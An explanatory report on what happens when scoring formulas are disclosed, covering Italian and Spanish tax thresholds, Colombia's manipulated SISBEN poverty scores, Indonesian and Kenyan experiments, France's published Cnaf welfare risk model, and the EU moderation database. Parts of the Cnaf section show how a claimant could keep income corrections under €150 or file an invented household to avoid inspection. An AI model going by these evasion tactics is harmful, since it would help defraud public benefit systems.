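Santoro and Fiorio also looked for links between audit risk and declarations among about 23,000 manufacturing firms in 2005. The law then partly protected firms that kept full accounts from these audits, because one year's shortfall wasn't enough to make them eligible. These firms declared about 3% less relative to their presumed revenue than firms with simplified accounts. But the difference disappeared in some checks, and past audit rates and fines had no clear effect. The researchers present their results as descriptive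 because they had no data from before the scheme.

Italy removed the shield against audits in 2006, which allowed a better test. Santoro (2017), in *Do small businesses respond to a change in tax audit rules?*, found that reported profits and turnover then rose among the businesses most likely to think the change had raised their audit risk.

### Why each firm needs its own target

A threshold raises declarations only if it is close to what a firm really earns. If Italy had set a single threshold of 100, a café earning 40 couldn't have reached it honestly and would have ignored it. A wholesaler earning 1,000, far above the threshold, would have concealed 27 instead of the 18 it might have concealed. Only firms earning a little more than 100 would have had a reason to declare more. Basing each firm's threshold on its predicted revenue gives many more firms that reason.

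The prediction also has to be reasonably accurate. If the authority raises the threshold in the worked example from 100 to 110, the firm earning 110 can reach it only by declaring everything it earns, so it declares 92 instead of 100. A firm earning 125 raises its declaration from 100 to 110. Privileggi (2009), in *A model of the Italian cut-off system for taxing small businesses*, shows that under certain conditions, making the scheme stricter can increase total evasion and reduce tax revenue.

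### Spain's threshold works in the opposite direction

Spain monitors companies more closely if they report more than €6 million in revenue, a threshold that is the same for all companies. A 2018 study by Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found that some companies under-report their revenue to stay below it and avoid the extra monitoring.

Suppose the audit risks in the worked example are reversed, so that the risk is 5% for firms that declare less than 100 and 20% for all others. A firm earning 140 now declares just under 100. It would have declared 122 if the risk were 20% for every firm and 113 if it were 5%, so the threshold makes it declare less than either flat rate would. All firms earning between 127 and about 147 do the same.

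Declarations would cluster near the threshold in both countries, just above it in Italy and just below it in Spain. An Italian business that under-reports its revenue has to declare more, and pay more tax, to lower its audit risk. A Spanish company can lower both its audit risk and its tax bill by under-reporting its revenue to stay below the threshold.

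## A score formula made known: Colombia, Indonesia and Kenya

Italian businesses could game their thresholds because they supplied the figures themselves. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula for a poverty score, and their offices held the answers used to calculate it. Two later experiments give clearer evidence of cause and effect because they randomly varied what people learned. In Indonesia, the government added a question about televisions to a welfare census in some provinces, and in Kenya, researchers showed some phone users the exact formula that set their pay.

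### Colombia's poverty score

In the early 1990s Colombia set up SISBEN, a system for choosing who benefits from social programmes. It relies on a proxy means test, which estimates how poor a family is from facts that are easier to observe than long-term income. Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods and asked about housing, utilities, schooling, earnings and family members. A computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or below could get subsidised health insurance and, after 2002, other help such as housing improvements and food for the elderly.

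The central government wrote the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality decided when to hold the interviews and processed the answers itself. Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. In the early years, they found no clear break in the scores at the threshold of 47. From 1998, far more families scored just below the threshold than just above it, the same kind of bunching as in Italy, and the gap widened over time.

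### How the cheating came to light

Camacho and Conover used the formula to recalculate every score from the recorded answers. Most scores matched, so the people who cheated had mainly changed the answers and let the program calculate the scores. Four municipalities in one state, however, recorded whole-number scores, all below 47, that the formula could not have produced.

The researchers then looked for families with almost identical answers in the same municipality and month. They flagged about 415,000 people, 97% of whom had scores below 47. In a national survey from 1993, before anyone had a reason to lie, only about half of people scored that low. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31. Their records all listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry clerk.

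That points to officials rather than families, because a family could not have arranged for thousands of strangers to give the same answers. Families cheated too, and there were stories of people hiding possessions or borrowing children for the interview.

Local politicians had a motive to cheat, because a family that gained health insurance might vote for them. Mayors could not serve two terms in a row, but they could help their party's next candidate or run for another post later. Camacho and Conover compared the share of interviews scoring just below 47 with the share just above it in the six months before each mayoral election. The gap was larger where the previous election had been close, but closeness made no difference outside those six months. The gap was slightly smaller where more people read the main national newspaper, which may mean the press made cheating riskier.

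### Was the release of the formula to blame?

The timing suggests that it was, and Camacho and Conover ruled out several other explanations. They worked through about 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no break at 47, so the formula itself does not produce extra scores just below that point. A recession in 1999 made many people poorer, but household surveys from 1997 and 2003 show no break at 47 either. Municipalities also did not switch to interviewing mainly in poorer neighbourhoods.

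Still, every municipality received the formula at about the same time, so there is no comparison group of officials who lacked it. Families were also learning in these years that an interview alone did not entitle them to anything, which gave politicians a new reason to lower scores. Officials already had the scoring program, so they could presumably have found qualifying answers by trial and error. About 9% of the people with suspicious answers were interviewed before 1998.

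Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. Releasing the formula very probably made this cheating easier, but it can't account for all of it. Some of the money may have reached poor people whom the formula had wrongly excluded.

Colombia began a second census in 2003 with a new questionnaire and a secret formula, and restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Secrecy did not end the cheating. Camacho and Conover cite a study that found individuals manipulating the second census as well. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from recalculating scores or recognising an impossible one.

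### Indonesia's television question

Indonesia also uses a census of household possessions to decide who qualifies for anti-poverty programmes. *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment within this census of 25 million households. In randomly chosen provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile phone SIM cards. Households there could guess that owning these things might count against them, but the experiment did not disclose any of the formula's weights.

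Six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions in a separate survey, a drop that *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) puts at 16%. The drop then faded. Banerjee and colleagues found no change in actual television sales, so people seem to have hidden their televisions from the interviewer rather than gone without them. They also found no change in reported or actual SIM card ownership.

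The experiment had a sample of 297,276 households, according to *The Impact of Social Program Targeting Strategies on Reported and Actual Asset Ownership in Indonesia*, a summary by the poverty research centre J-PAL. But the government assigned the questions by province, and Indonesia had only 34 provinces, so the experiment is less precise than the number of households suggests.

The amount of aid such answers would misdirect depends on how much weight the formula gives a television. Suppose 20 households in 100 own one and reported ownership falls by 16%. About 3 households in 100 would then appear slightly poorer than they are, and only those close to the threshold would wrongly become eligible. The effect would probably be small in a long questionnaire, but it would be larger if the formula relied heavily on a few possessions that are easy to hide.

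### Measuring how easily people can change an input

Digital lenders in Kenya decide on small loans partly from how applicants use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that imitated these lenders, and 1,557 people in Nairobi took part in their study. The app recorded when people called or texted, but not what they said. It turned these records and other data into more than 1,000 measures of behaviour. The latest version of the study is *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025).

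The researchers first paid participants to change one behaviour at a time. One offer was 12 Kenyan shillings, or about 12 US cents, for every incoming call that week. The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random, then compared the results with weeks in which phone use did not affect anyone's pay.

The researchers assumed that the burden of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change. If a woman normally makes x₀ calls a week and makes x instead, the burden is ½c(x − x₀)², where c measures how hard it is to change the number of calls. If each call earns her β cents, she will make β/c extra calls, because beyond that point the added burden of another call exceeds what it earns. They knew β and observed the extra calls, so they could calculate c.

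| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra units for a reward of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average call length, in seconds | 3,108,632 | almost none |

People could change their texting very easily, probably because they can send texts quickly and ask friends to reply. Changing their calls took more effort, and they could hardly change their average call length. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

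Predictions would not have been a good substitute for these measurements. The researchers asked 171 people, including academics and staff of the research centre, to predict how Kenyans would respond, and the predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty of changing each behaviour. Predictions listed in an online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) imply that texts are about 1.4 times as easy to change as calls, but the experiment found that they were nearly 14 times as easy.

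### Training a model to expect gaming

An ordinary model gives most weight to the inputs that predicted best before anyone had a reason to change them. Björkegren and colleagues instead trained a model to predict well after people had responded to it. With a single input, it chooses the weight β and a constant α that make this squared error as small as possible, averaged over everyone:

(y − α − β(x₀ + β/c))²

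Here y is the right payment for a person and x₀ is their natural behaviour. The added β/c is the predicted change in people's behaviour in response to the model's own weight. An ordinary model leaves this term out.

In one challenge, the app paid people more if it guessed that they had a high income. The ordinary formula deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, so the equation predicts that a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts and gain 4.5 cents. The model trained to expect gaming deducted only 0.107 cents. At that rate she would send 3 fewer texts and gain 0.3 cents. Cutting the weight by about three-quarters cuts the distortion by more than nine-tenths, because people respond less and each text also matters less. (The second formula had a separate deduction for evening texts, which this example leaves out.)

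Gaming makes the formula less accurate because some people are better at it than others. A person who is good at gaming gets more than someone with the same income who is bad at it, and the formula can't distinguish the first person from someone who really earns more. If everyone gained the same 4.5 cents, gaming wouldn't reduce accuracy, because the researchers could lower every payment by that amount.

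Companies more often keep their formula secret and retrain the model when its accuracy drops. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this on their Kenyan data. The retrained model nearly matched their own method after about four rounds, then got worse. In another simulation, designed to show how much damage gaming can do, the retrained model never stopped switching between heavy and light reliance on an input that was easy to change.

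An agency could also drop the inputs that are easiest to change. The researchers found that this discarded useful information and sometimes left the model with no inputs that predicted well enough to use.

### Hidden and disclosed formulas

In the last stage of the experiment, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings ($10) a week if it guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as high income or high intelligence. Participants were randomly assigned a formula from either the ordinary model or the one trained to account for gaming. They were also randomly assigned to see only the goal and the reward, or to see the formula as well. Those shown the formula could see how much each call or text would earn or cost them, and could try out different numbers on a calculator in the app. Once people had seen the formula for a goal, they never got the hidden version of that goal.

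People who didn't know the formula often guessed wrong. Only 38.5% of the average changes in their behaviour went in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4% among people who could see it. Many of these changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers measured each model's error as the typical gap between what the app paid and what it should have paid, giving more weight to large gaps.

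| Model | Error with formula hidden | Error with formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Trained to expect gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the formula increased the ordinary model's error by 23%. In strategic classification theory, this is a negative "price of opacity", because hiding the formula reduced error. If the operator both disclosed the formula and switched to the second model, the error would rise by 9.3%, from $3.78 to $4.13. The 2020 version of the study put this increase at about 8%, but it combined only three of the characteristics that the app predicted, while the 2025 version combines eight.

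The 9.3% is an estimate, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. That estimate compares the new model with the old one. The new model's error was about 11% higher than when the model was hidden.

The average also hides differences between goals. For the income formula, disclosure raised the ordinary model's error by only about 4%, and the difference between the two disclosed models could easily be due to chance. In the training data, phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so paying everyone the same amount would have been only about 1% less accurate than using a formula. Even mild gaming could eliminate that advantage.

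Before disclosing a formula, an agency might want to know how much disclosure would increase the formula's error. Björkegren and colleagues predicted this from the first stage of the experiment, when participants had seen which behaviours might matter but not the final formulas. For the model trained to expect gaming, they predicted a 9.8% increase in error, close to the actual 9.3%. Their prediction for the ordinary model was much less accurate. They predicted an error of $7.78 after disclosure, but the actual error was $4.64.

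### Who could change the inputs

| | Colombia | Indonesia | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people learned | the full formula | that televisions might count | the full formula |
| Who could change the inputs | officials, and families to some extent | households, in their answers | participants, by using their phones differently |
| Checks on the inputs | interviewers saw homes and documents, but officials processed the answers | the survey relied on households' own reports | the app recorded phone use automatically |
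| What was at stake | health insurance, and votes | anti-poverty benefits | up to $10 a week |

Gaming the formula took more effort in Kenya, where participants had to make more calls for the app to record more. An Indonesian household could hide a television just by not mentioning it, and a Colombian official could change a thousand families' answers at a keyboard.

A model trained to expect gaming would therefore have done little for Colombia. Such a model shifts weight from inputs that are easy to change to inputs that are hard to change. A family can't easily add or remove a bathroom, but a data entry clerk can falsify that answer as easily as any other. Colombia needed someone from outside the municipality to check the answers, for example by revisiting a random sample of homes. Such checks would catch false answers whether or not anyone had published the formula.

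The Colombian government also gave the formula to the people best placed to abuse it. Nobody tested what would have happened if it had published the formula. More families might have lied in their interviews, but journalists and residents could have checked whether families' scores made sense if the interview answers had been published too. Publishing the answers would have exposed details of poor families' lives.

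### Small payments and organised fraud

The $10 maximum makes the Kenyan rewards look larger than they were. Under the ordinary income formula, one more call earned about 0.6 cents. Compared with weeks without a reward, people who saw that formula made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. Together with a small change in the texts they received, this earned them roughly 15 cents, though the averages are imprecise. That is too little for most people to go to much trouble, or for anyone to bribe an official or buy a second phone.

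In other ways the experiment made gaming unusually easy. The researchers had discussed with participants how to change each behaviour, the app included a calculator, and nobody risked a penalty. Ordinary benefit claimants would have more to gain but much less help, so they might game a published formula either more or less than the participants did.

Organised fraud differs in kind from what the participants did. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg story about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals for several months. He worked out the formula, took $30,000 in one day and vanished. If he used every card, he averaged $1,000 on each, a hundred times the most that a participant could earn in a week. The researchers' equation would predict a change in behaviour a hundred times as large, but they tested it only on small rewards. A fraudster can also set his phones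 to text each other automatically, which would let him easily change inputs that the participants found hard to change.

He also did this without any disclosure. A published formula would have saved him several months of testing, and might have attracted people who lacked the patience for it. The Kenyan experiment can't show how much extra fraud publishing a formula would cause, because each participant used their own phone, for small sums, and couldn't scale up a trick that worked.

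## A welfare fraud model made public: French family benefits

On 15 January 2026 Cnaf, the French national family benefits fund, put the source code of its risk model on its website. Its 101 local funds pay family, housing, disability and minimum-income benefits to 13.8 million households. The model scores every household each month, and inspectors use the resulting ranking to help choose whom to check. Anyone can now look up each input and its weight, which neither the IRS nor the Dutch government allowed for the systems described earlier.

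Two years after payment, Cnaf had still not corrected €5.1 billion of errors in claimants' declarations, according to a report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament.

### From refusal to publication

Cnaf had previously refused to disclose the code of the version in use, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026), a French digital rights group. French law gives everyone a right to official documents, including source code, but exempts documents whose release would hamper the detection or prevention of offences. The exemption isn't specific to fraud models, so the outcome of a dispute depends on how much a particular piece of code would help an offender.

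The exhibits to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a court brief of 30 January 2026, show that the commission reviewing refused requests gave its opinion in December 2022, and that Cnaf then released parts of the code for older versions. La Quadrature du Net could list the variables and weights used in the 2010 and 2014 versions. It says that a low income, unemployment, the minimum income benefit and disability benefits raise a household's score.

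Cnaf had replaced the old versions of the model with one built in 2018, which local funds used from late 2019 until the end of 2025, so the old code was only a partial guide to the newer one.

According to La Quadrature du Net, Cnaf still defended withholding the code of the version under challenge in a court filing of 20 January, five days after publishing the 2026 model, and didn't mention the publication. The group formally requested the 2018 code on 28 January and had no answer two days later. The risk of gaming is a weak reason to withhold a model that is no longer used to select anyone. The old code still matters to the lawsuit because the 2018 model was in use in September 2024, when the challenged decision was made.

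### What the model predicts

The model predicts overpayments whatever their cause, although people usually call it a fraud model. Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) defines the target as an overpayment totalling at least €600 and lasting at least six months. Only 7% of the checks that the previous model prompted in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud.

Cnaf chose to look only for overpayments. It estimates that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. But a quarter of the money its checks correct is owed to claimants, so a critic could reasonably ask for a model that looks for both.

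The model is a logistic regression, which Cnaf says it chose because people can understand it. Cnaf fitted it to 12,000 randomly selected cases that inspectors had checked, 18% of which contained the kind of overpayment the model is meant to detect. Because the sample was random, as in the IRS's research audits, the model didn't learn only from people who already looked suspicious, which was a problem with Rotterdam's model. Random sampling can't correct for the inspectors' mistakes, though. Cnaf also leaves the model unchanged for several years, so that the cases it selects don't influence it.

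Cnaf uses two regressions because the income forms for two benefits have changed. Since March 2025, the quarterly forms for the minimum income benefit (RSA) and the *prime d'activité*, which tops up low wages, have arrived already filled in with data from employers and social security bodies. Pre-filling removes many mistakes, so Cnaf uses a 17-variable model for the months before it and an 11-variable model for the months after. Two of the four published programs calculate the scores, a third detects corrections to the pre-filled figures, and the last combines the results.

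Cnaf left out nationality, gender, address, past checks and disputes, and nearly all data on behaviour, such as how often someone logs in or phones. Its principle was to keep a sensitive variable only if benefit rules explained its link to overpayments. A child's age passed this test because some payments stop at a certain age. Nationality would arguably have passed too, since foreigners face extra conditions, but Cnaf removed it as too sensitive. Cnaf allowed disability benefits in, but they dropped out because they didn't improve the prediction enough.

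### One household's score

Cnaf's table gives an odds ratio for each answer. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds of a large overpayment, and the ratios for different inputs multiply together.

Take a couple with two young children. One parent earns slightly more than the minimum wage, and the other has no job. They receive €600 a month in benefits, including €200 of *prime d'activité*.

| Fact about the household | Before pre-filling | After pre-filling |
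|---|---|---|
| Partner has no job | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Benefits of €200 to €1,400 a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| *Prime d'activité* of €150 to €250 a month | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Income of 1 to 1.5 times the minimum wage | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Answered the question about maintenance payments | 1.9 | not used |
| All ratios multiplied | 7.7 | 4.7 |

Every other ratio for this family is 1, so its odds of a large overpayment are 7.7 times those of a baseline household under the first model and 4.7 times under the second. The table doesn't give the baseline risk. If it were 5% (odds of 1 to 19), this family's risk would be 7.7 ÷ (7.7 + 19) = 29% under the first model and 20% under the second.

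Cnaf then averages the two scores, weighting each by how many of the past 24 months its model covers. On 1 March 2026 each model covered 12 months, so the family's combined score would be about 24%, if the two scores are probabilities. From March 2027 only the second model will count.

The maintenance variable seems mainly to pick out households that have to fill in quarterly income forms, which are a common source of mistakes, although the row looks as if Cnaf is penalising separated parents. The ratio is 1.9 both for claimants who declare that they receive maintenance and for those who declare that they don't, and together they make up 55% of the sample. It is 1 only for people to whom the question doesn't apply. Readers needed the weights to work this out, because a list of inputs would not have shown that the two answers have the same ratio.

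### Which inputs could a claimant change?

The table applies Cofone and Strandburg's three tests for gaming to the second model: whether a proxy is loose, whether it is easy to change, and whether changing it would lead to a wrong decision. The ratios come from Cnaf, and the last column is a judgement based on how the benefits work.

| Input | Most extreme ratio | Could a claimant use it to lower her score? |
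|---|---|---|
| Work situation of claimant and partner | 0.6 (retired) | mainly by hiding a partner who has no job (1.3) |
| Child over 19 in the household | 2.1 | by removing the child, and losing any benefit for him |
| Legal guardian handles the file | 0.3 | no |
| Total benefits | 2.9 | by claiming less |
| *Prime d'activité* | 2.6 | by claiming less |
| Income | 0.4 | hardly, because employers report wages |
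| Self-employment | 1.8 | yes, by not declaring it |
| Downward corrections to pre-filled income | 2.9 | yes, by keeping them small or rare |
| Student keeps housing over the summer | 1.2 | probably only by giving up summer housing aid |
| Monthly forms for a childminder or home childcare | 0.6 | only by using such childcare |
| Interruptions in RSA | 1.8 | hardly, because Cnaf's own records show them |

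Most of these are poor targets for gaming. Cnaf calculates the benefit amounts itself, so a claimant can lower those ratios only by taking less money. For example, a fraudster who keeps his total below €200 a month to look low-risk also limits how much he can steal.

Corrections to pre-filled income are the weak point. The ratio of 2.9 applies when a claimant has lowered the pre-filled figure on at least two quarterly forms, by more than €150 a month on average, and a specialist unit hasn't reviewed the changes. This category has the highest share of large overpayments in Cnaf's sample, at 48%. Being in it would raise the example family's score in the second model from 20% to 42%. But a claimant who knows the rule can lower the figure by €140 a month and keep the ratio at 1. RSA falls by roughly a euro for each euro of income, so in six months she could gain about €840, well above the €600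 that defines the target.

She would be taking a risk, since officials may compare her figures with those her employer has filed. An honest claimant may suffer more from the publication. If her employer has reported her wages wrongly, she now knows that correcting the form could prompt a visit from an inspector, and she may accept a smaller payment instead. Only about 4% of forms involve a request for changes, so few people face this choice.

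The self-employment variable has a similar flaw. Its ratio of 1.8 applies to people who declare such work, so someone who hides all of it gets a ratio of 1. But people already had good reason to hide it before January 2026, because declared income also reduces their benefits.

An organised fraudster can invent a whole household. Suppose he uses a stolen identity to open an RSA claim for a single person with no income. Under the second model, the claim's only ratio above 1 would be the 1.8 for total benefits. With a baseline of 5%, it would score 9%, less than half the honest family's score. The low score is deliberate, because people with no income have little to declare wrongly, but it means the model offers almost no protection against this kind of fraud, and anyone can now work that out.

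Cnaf relies on a separate national unit for organised fraud. Cnaf's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) describes a man who created false RSA claims across 29 local funds, some in the names of sports stars, and received a four-year prison sentence in 2025. The unit gave local funds 13 sets of cases to check that year, covering risks such as forged documents and undeclared income from online platforms. Cnaf has published the model, which mostly finds mistakes, but not the detailed criteria this unit uses. Publishing the model is therefore much less dangerous than it would be if the model were Cnaf's only defence.

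### A ranking without a fixed threshold

A claimant who knows the weights still can't tell whether an inspector will check her. No cutoff score is published. Inspectors receive a list ranked from highest score to lowest and work through as much of it as they can, so the effective cutoff depends on staffing and on other claimants' scores, as it does for the American DIF score.

The local funds carried out 254,158 checks based on the model in 2021 and about a third fewer in 2024 (166,000, equal to roughly 1.2% of households). A score just high enough to trigger a check in 2021 could therefore have been too low in 2024. The threshold may now fall, because Cnaf wants to shift staff to these checks as pre-filling makes others unnecessary.

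Inspectors can also depart from the list. They group home visits to save travel, and since March 2026 they must normally wait 24 months before using the model to check the same household again. But they check nearly all of the cases with the highest 1% of scores, according to November 2025 minutes of Cnaf's ethics committee quoted by La Quadrature du Net.

To estimate her chances of being checked, a claimant would need to know the distribution of scores in her area and the number of checks planned there. An organised group might learn something about the threshold by filing many claims and seeing which ones are checked, but a single household can learn very little this way.

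The missing information also limits public scrutiny. Cnaf has published the new model's rule but no results. Judging by Cnaf's sample, random selection would find a large overpayment in about 18% of cases, and readers can't yet tell how far the model improves on that. Cnaf plans to compare the model with random selection and with choosing the households that receive the most money. In Britain, DWP has published some results but kept its rule secret.

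### How large a role does the model play?

In 2024, the model accounted for 6.5% of the checks that a person carried out, on documents or in a face-to-face meeting. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) emphasises the model's share of all 31.5 million checks, which was less than 1%. That figure is not very informative, because 92% of those checks were automatic comparisons with other agencies' data.

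Among face-to-face checks alone, which are the most intrusive, it was 46%. (Cnaf's figures don't quite agree with each other. It also says that a third of the model's 166,000 checks were of this type, which would be about 60% of the 91,000 such checks that year.)

### What critics did with the weights

In October 2024, 15 organisations including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the scoring. Ten more have since joined the case (no. 498440). In a January brief, two weeks after Cnaf published the weights, the plaintiffs' lawyer went through them one by one.

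French law bans unfavourable treatment because of family situation or economic vulnerability, among other grounds. A ratio above 1 makes a check more likely, so he argues that any such ratio attached to one of those grounds is direct discrimination. He cites the ratios of 1.3 for a partner without a job, 2.1 for a child over 19 and 2.6 for a larger *prime d'activité*. He also found that the code applies the ratios for children who are students or out of work only to those over 16, a detail that Cnaf's explanation omits.

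Cnaf answers that it needs these facts to calculate benefits anyway. The plaintiffs reply that calculating someone's benefit from her income doesn't disadvantage her, but choosing her for inspection because of that income does. The distinction is fair, but their test would rule out almost any risk model for means-tested benefits, since the risk of a wrong payment depends heavily on income and on how much a household receives. The brief mentions the low ratio for households earning twice the minimum wage but leaves out the ratios below 1 for larger family allowances. French law permits such criteria if they serve a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means, so the comparison with simpler methods of selection could matter more than any single weight.

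The plaintiffs used an internal Cnaf study from October 2025 to show which groups score highest, because the weights can't show this. The study compares the 5% of households with the highest scores with all claimants. According to the brief, single parents, especially single mothers, are over-represented in that 5%, as are households in which the claimant or partner comes from outside the EU. Neither model uses gender or nationality, so the disparity must come through other inputs, as it probably did in the British model.

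La Quadrature du Net reports that Cnaf disputed the reliability of its own study in court. The study is limited as evidence because it covers high scores rather than actual checks, and over-representation alone doesn't show whether a group is checked more than its rate of overpayments would justify. The plaintiffs think the pattern is very unlikely to disappear among the households that inspectors choose, which seems right because inspectors follow the top of the list closely. The plaintiffs obtained the study because Cnaf had shared it with its ethics committee, where some of them sit.

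The plaintiffs also argue that the score is an automated decision under EU data protection law, even though a person decides whether to open a check. They rely on a 2023 ruling in which the EU's top court reached the same conclusion about a German credit score. In October 2025 the French ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, sent an opinion to the court hearing the case, and La Quadrature du Net says it confirmed serious discrimination.

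The written phase was due to close at the end of January 2026, and the plaintiffs expected a hearing in the spring. No hearing or ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

### Has anyone changed their behaviour?

There is no public evidence yet on whether publishing the model has led to gaming. Cnaf reported in April 2026 that it had detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, 13% more than the year before, but the new model came into use only after that period. Later totals will also be hard to interpret, because Cnaf expects its checks to find less in 2026 and 2027 as pre-filling prevents mistakes, and a fall caused by gaming would look much the same.

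The €150 limit on corrections allows a cleaner test, because pre-filled forms went nationwide in March 2025, about ten months before anyone outside Cnaf could read the limit in the published model. If claimants are using the limit, corrections just under €150 a month should have become more common since January 2026 compared with those just over it, similar to the bunching economists found in Italy. Cnaf could check this from the forms of its 6.4 million RSA and *prime d'activité* recipients. It could also use the 6,000 cases it checks at random each year to see whether large overpayments have become more frequent among households with low scores.

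## Individual moderation decisions made public: the EU database

Since September 2023, a public EU database has collected billions of decisions by online platforms to remove or restrict content. It does not include the models, weights or thresholds behind those decisions. Cnaf, by contrast, published its decision rule but no individual decisions.

### Two duties and an exemption for spam

The database comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. Article 17 requires hosting services, such as cloud storage and social networks, to send a statement of reasons to users whose content or accounts they restrict. According to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), the statement must give the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the law or contract term the content broke and why, and how the user can challenge the decision.

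Article 24(5) requires online platforms, meaning hosting services that also spread content to the public, to send a copy to the database. Platforms must first remove any personal data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The copy also leaves out the routes of appeal, because only the affected user needs them.

Article 17 does not require platforms to notify senders of "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which the Act's recital 55 describes as content spread by manipulating the service, for example with bots or fake accounts. Without a notice, there is nothing to copy to the database. If notices were required, a spammer who posted 1,000 versions of an advert from 1,000 accounts could use them to list the versions that failed. He can still check which posts have disappeared, but he may not notice if the platform has only made others less prominent.

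The exemption can hide mistakes, because the platform makes the first judgement about what counts as spam. If it wrongly treats an honest seller as a spammer, she gets no explanation and the public database has no entry for the decision.

### One entry, field by field

Suppose a video platform's model misclassifies a breastfeeding video as sexual content and removes it. The invented entry below uses the main fields from the European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical guide for platforms.

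| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Restriction | removal of content |
| Ground | incompatible with terms and conditions |
| Rule cited | community guidelines, nudity |
| Explanation | the content shows nudity |
| Facts relied on | found during our own checks |
| Category | other violation of provider's terms and conditions |
| Keyword (optional) | nudity |
| Type of content | video |
| Language (optional) | blank |
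| Date posted | 3 May 2026 |
| Date restricted | 3 May 2026 |
| Where it applies | the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway |
| Source | platform's own initiative |
| Detected automatically | yes |
| Decision | fully automated |
| Reference number | a code unique within the platform |

The platform has to choose one of 16 categories and can add others. It can use up to 2,000 characters for the explanation and 5,000 for the facts, which is plenty of room to say what was wrong with the video. But it can also fill these fields with a stock sentence, as it did here.

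A reader cannot discover the mistake from this entry. It contains neither the video nor a link to it, and a pornographic video could have produced an identical entry. The schema has no field for a score, a threshold, a model version or the result of an appeal. It has a field for the rule the platform applied, but the platform can keep its detailed instructions on what counts as nudity private.

Products are the exception, because a platform can give the barcode of a delisted item. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) quotes the researcher Paddy Leerssen, who thinks a more ambitious database would have included web addresses or other identifiers wherever possible.

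Brandes tested the schema against ten questions that he thinks a decision record should answer. It covers four in full, two in part and four not at all. The missing information includes how to challenge the decision, which the user is told privately, and whether anyone could work through the decision again and reach the same result.

Brandes also examined 25 real entries, one from each of 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the content broke the rule. A language model coded the entries and Brandes checked its work, with no independent human coder. The sample is also small, but it suggests that stock sentences are common.

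### How much the database holds

In early September 2026 the European Commission counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms described 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

We can learn little about social media from that share, because shopping sites file so many of the entries. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) report in *The DSA Transparency Database* that Google Shopping alone filed 67.8% of them in the first 100 days. Google Shopping still delists hundreds of millions of products a month, according to *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*, a site that tracks the filings.

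Under the European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024), each entry is searchable for six months and downloadable in a daily file for 18 months. After that, only aggregate statistics stay public, for five years. In practice, the files seem to stay available longer. The Commission's *Explore Data Overview* lists a five-year download period, and in August 2026 the Commission still listed a file from September 2023.

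### The first audits

Trujillo and his co-authors analysed all 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed in those first 100 days. They then compared the statements with the overall totals in the transparency reports that the same platforms must publish.

The figures for automation often differed between the platforms' own reports and the database. Meta reported that software automatically removed 94% of the content taken down on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, but neither platform marked any database entry as fully automated. Meta may have been counting the people who check the software's accuracy as part of each decision. TikTok, by contrast, reported less automation than the database showed. Its report put automatic removals at 45% for content other than adverts, compared with 95% in the database.

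X's entries were the least believable. X marked every decision as manual and as taken on the day the content appeared, and it described 99.8% of the content as synthetic media, such as AI-generated images. But in its own report, X said it had used automation for 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts.

X also filed only 466,000 statements in the 100 days, although its report listed 2.05 million actions over a partly overlapping 54-day period. The spam exemption might explain much of this gap, since X attributed about 1.89 million of those actions to platform manipulation and spam. But the exemption can't explain how X's staff could have judged every post by hand within a day.

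Seven of the eight platforms based nearly all their decisions on their own terms and conditions, while X cited the law every time. Platforms can tick a box to show that content was illegal as well as against their terms, but only Snapchat did so. The database is supposed to help people monitor the spread of illegal content, but if a platform removes an illegal threat under its own harassment rules and doesn't tick the box, the database doesn't record the threat as illegal.

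Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) studied 131 million statements from 15 platforms, including shops and app stores, and also found inconsistencies. They warned that a platform might use its statements mainly to look compliant.

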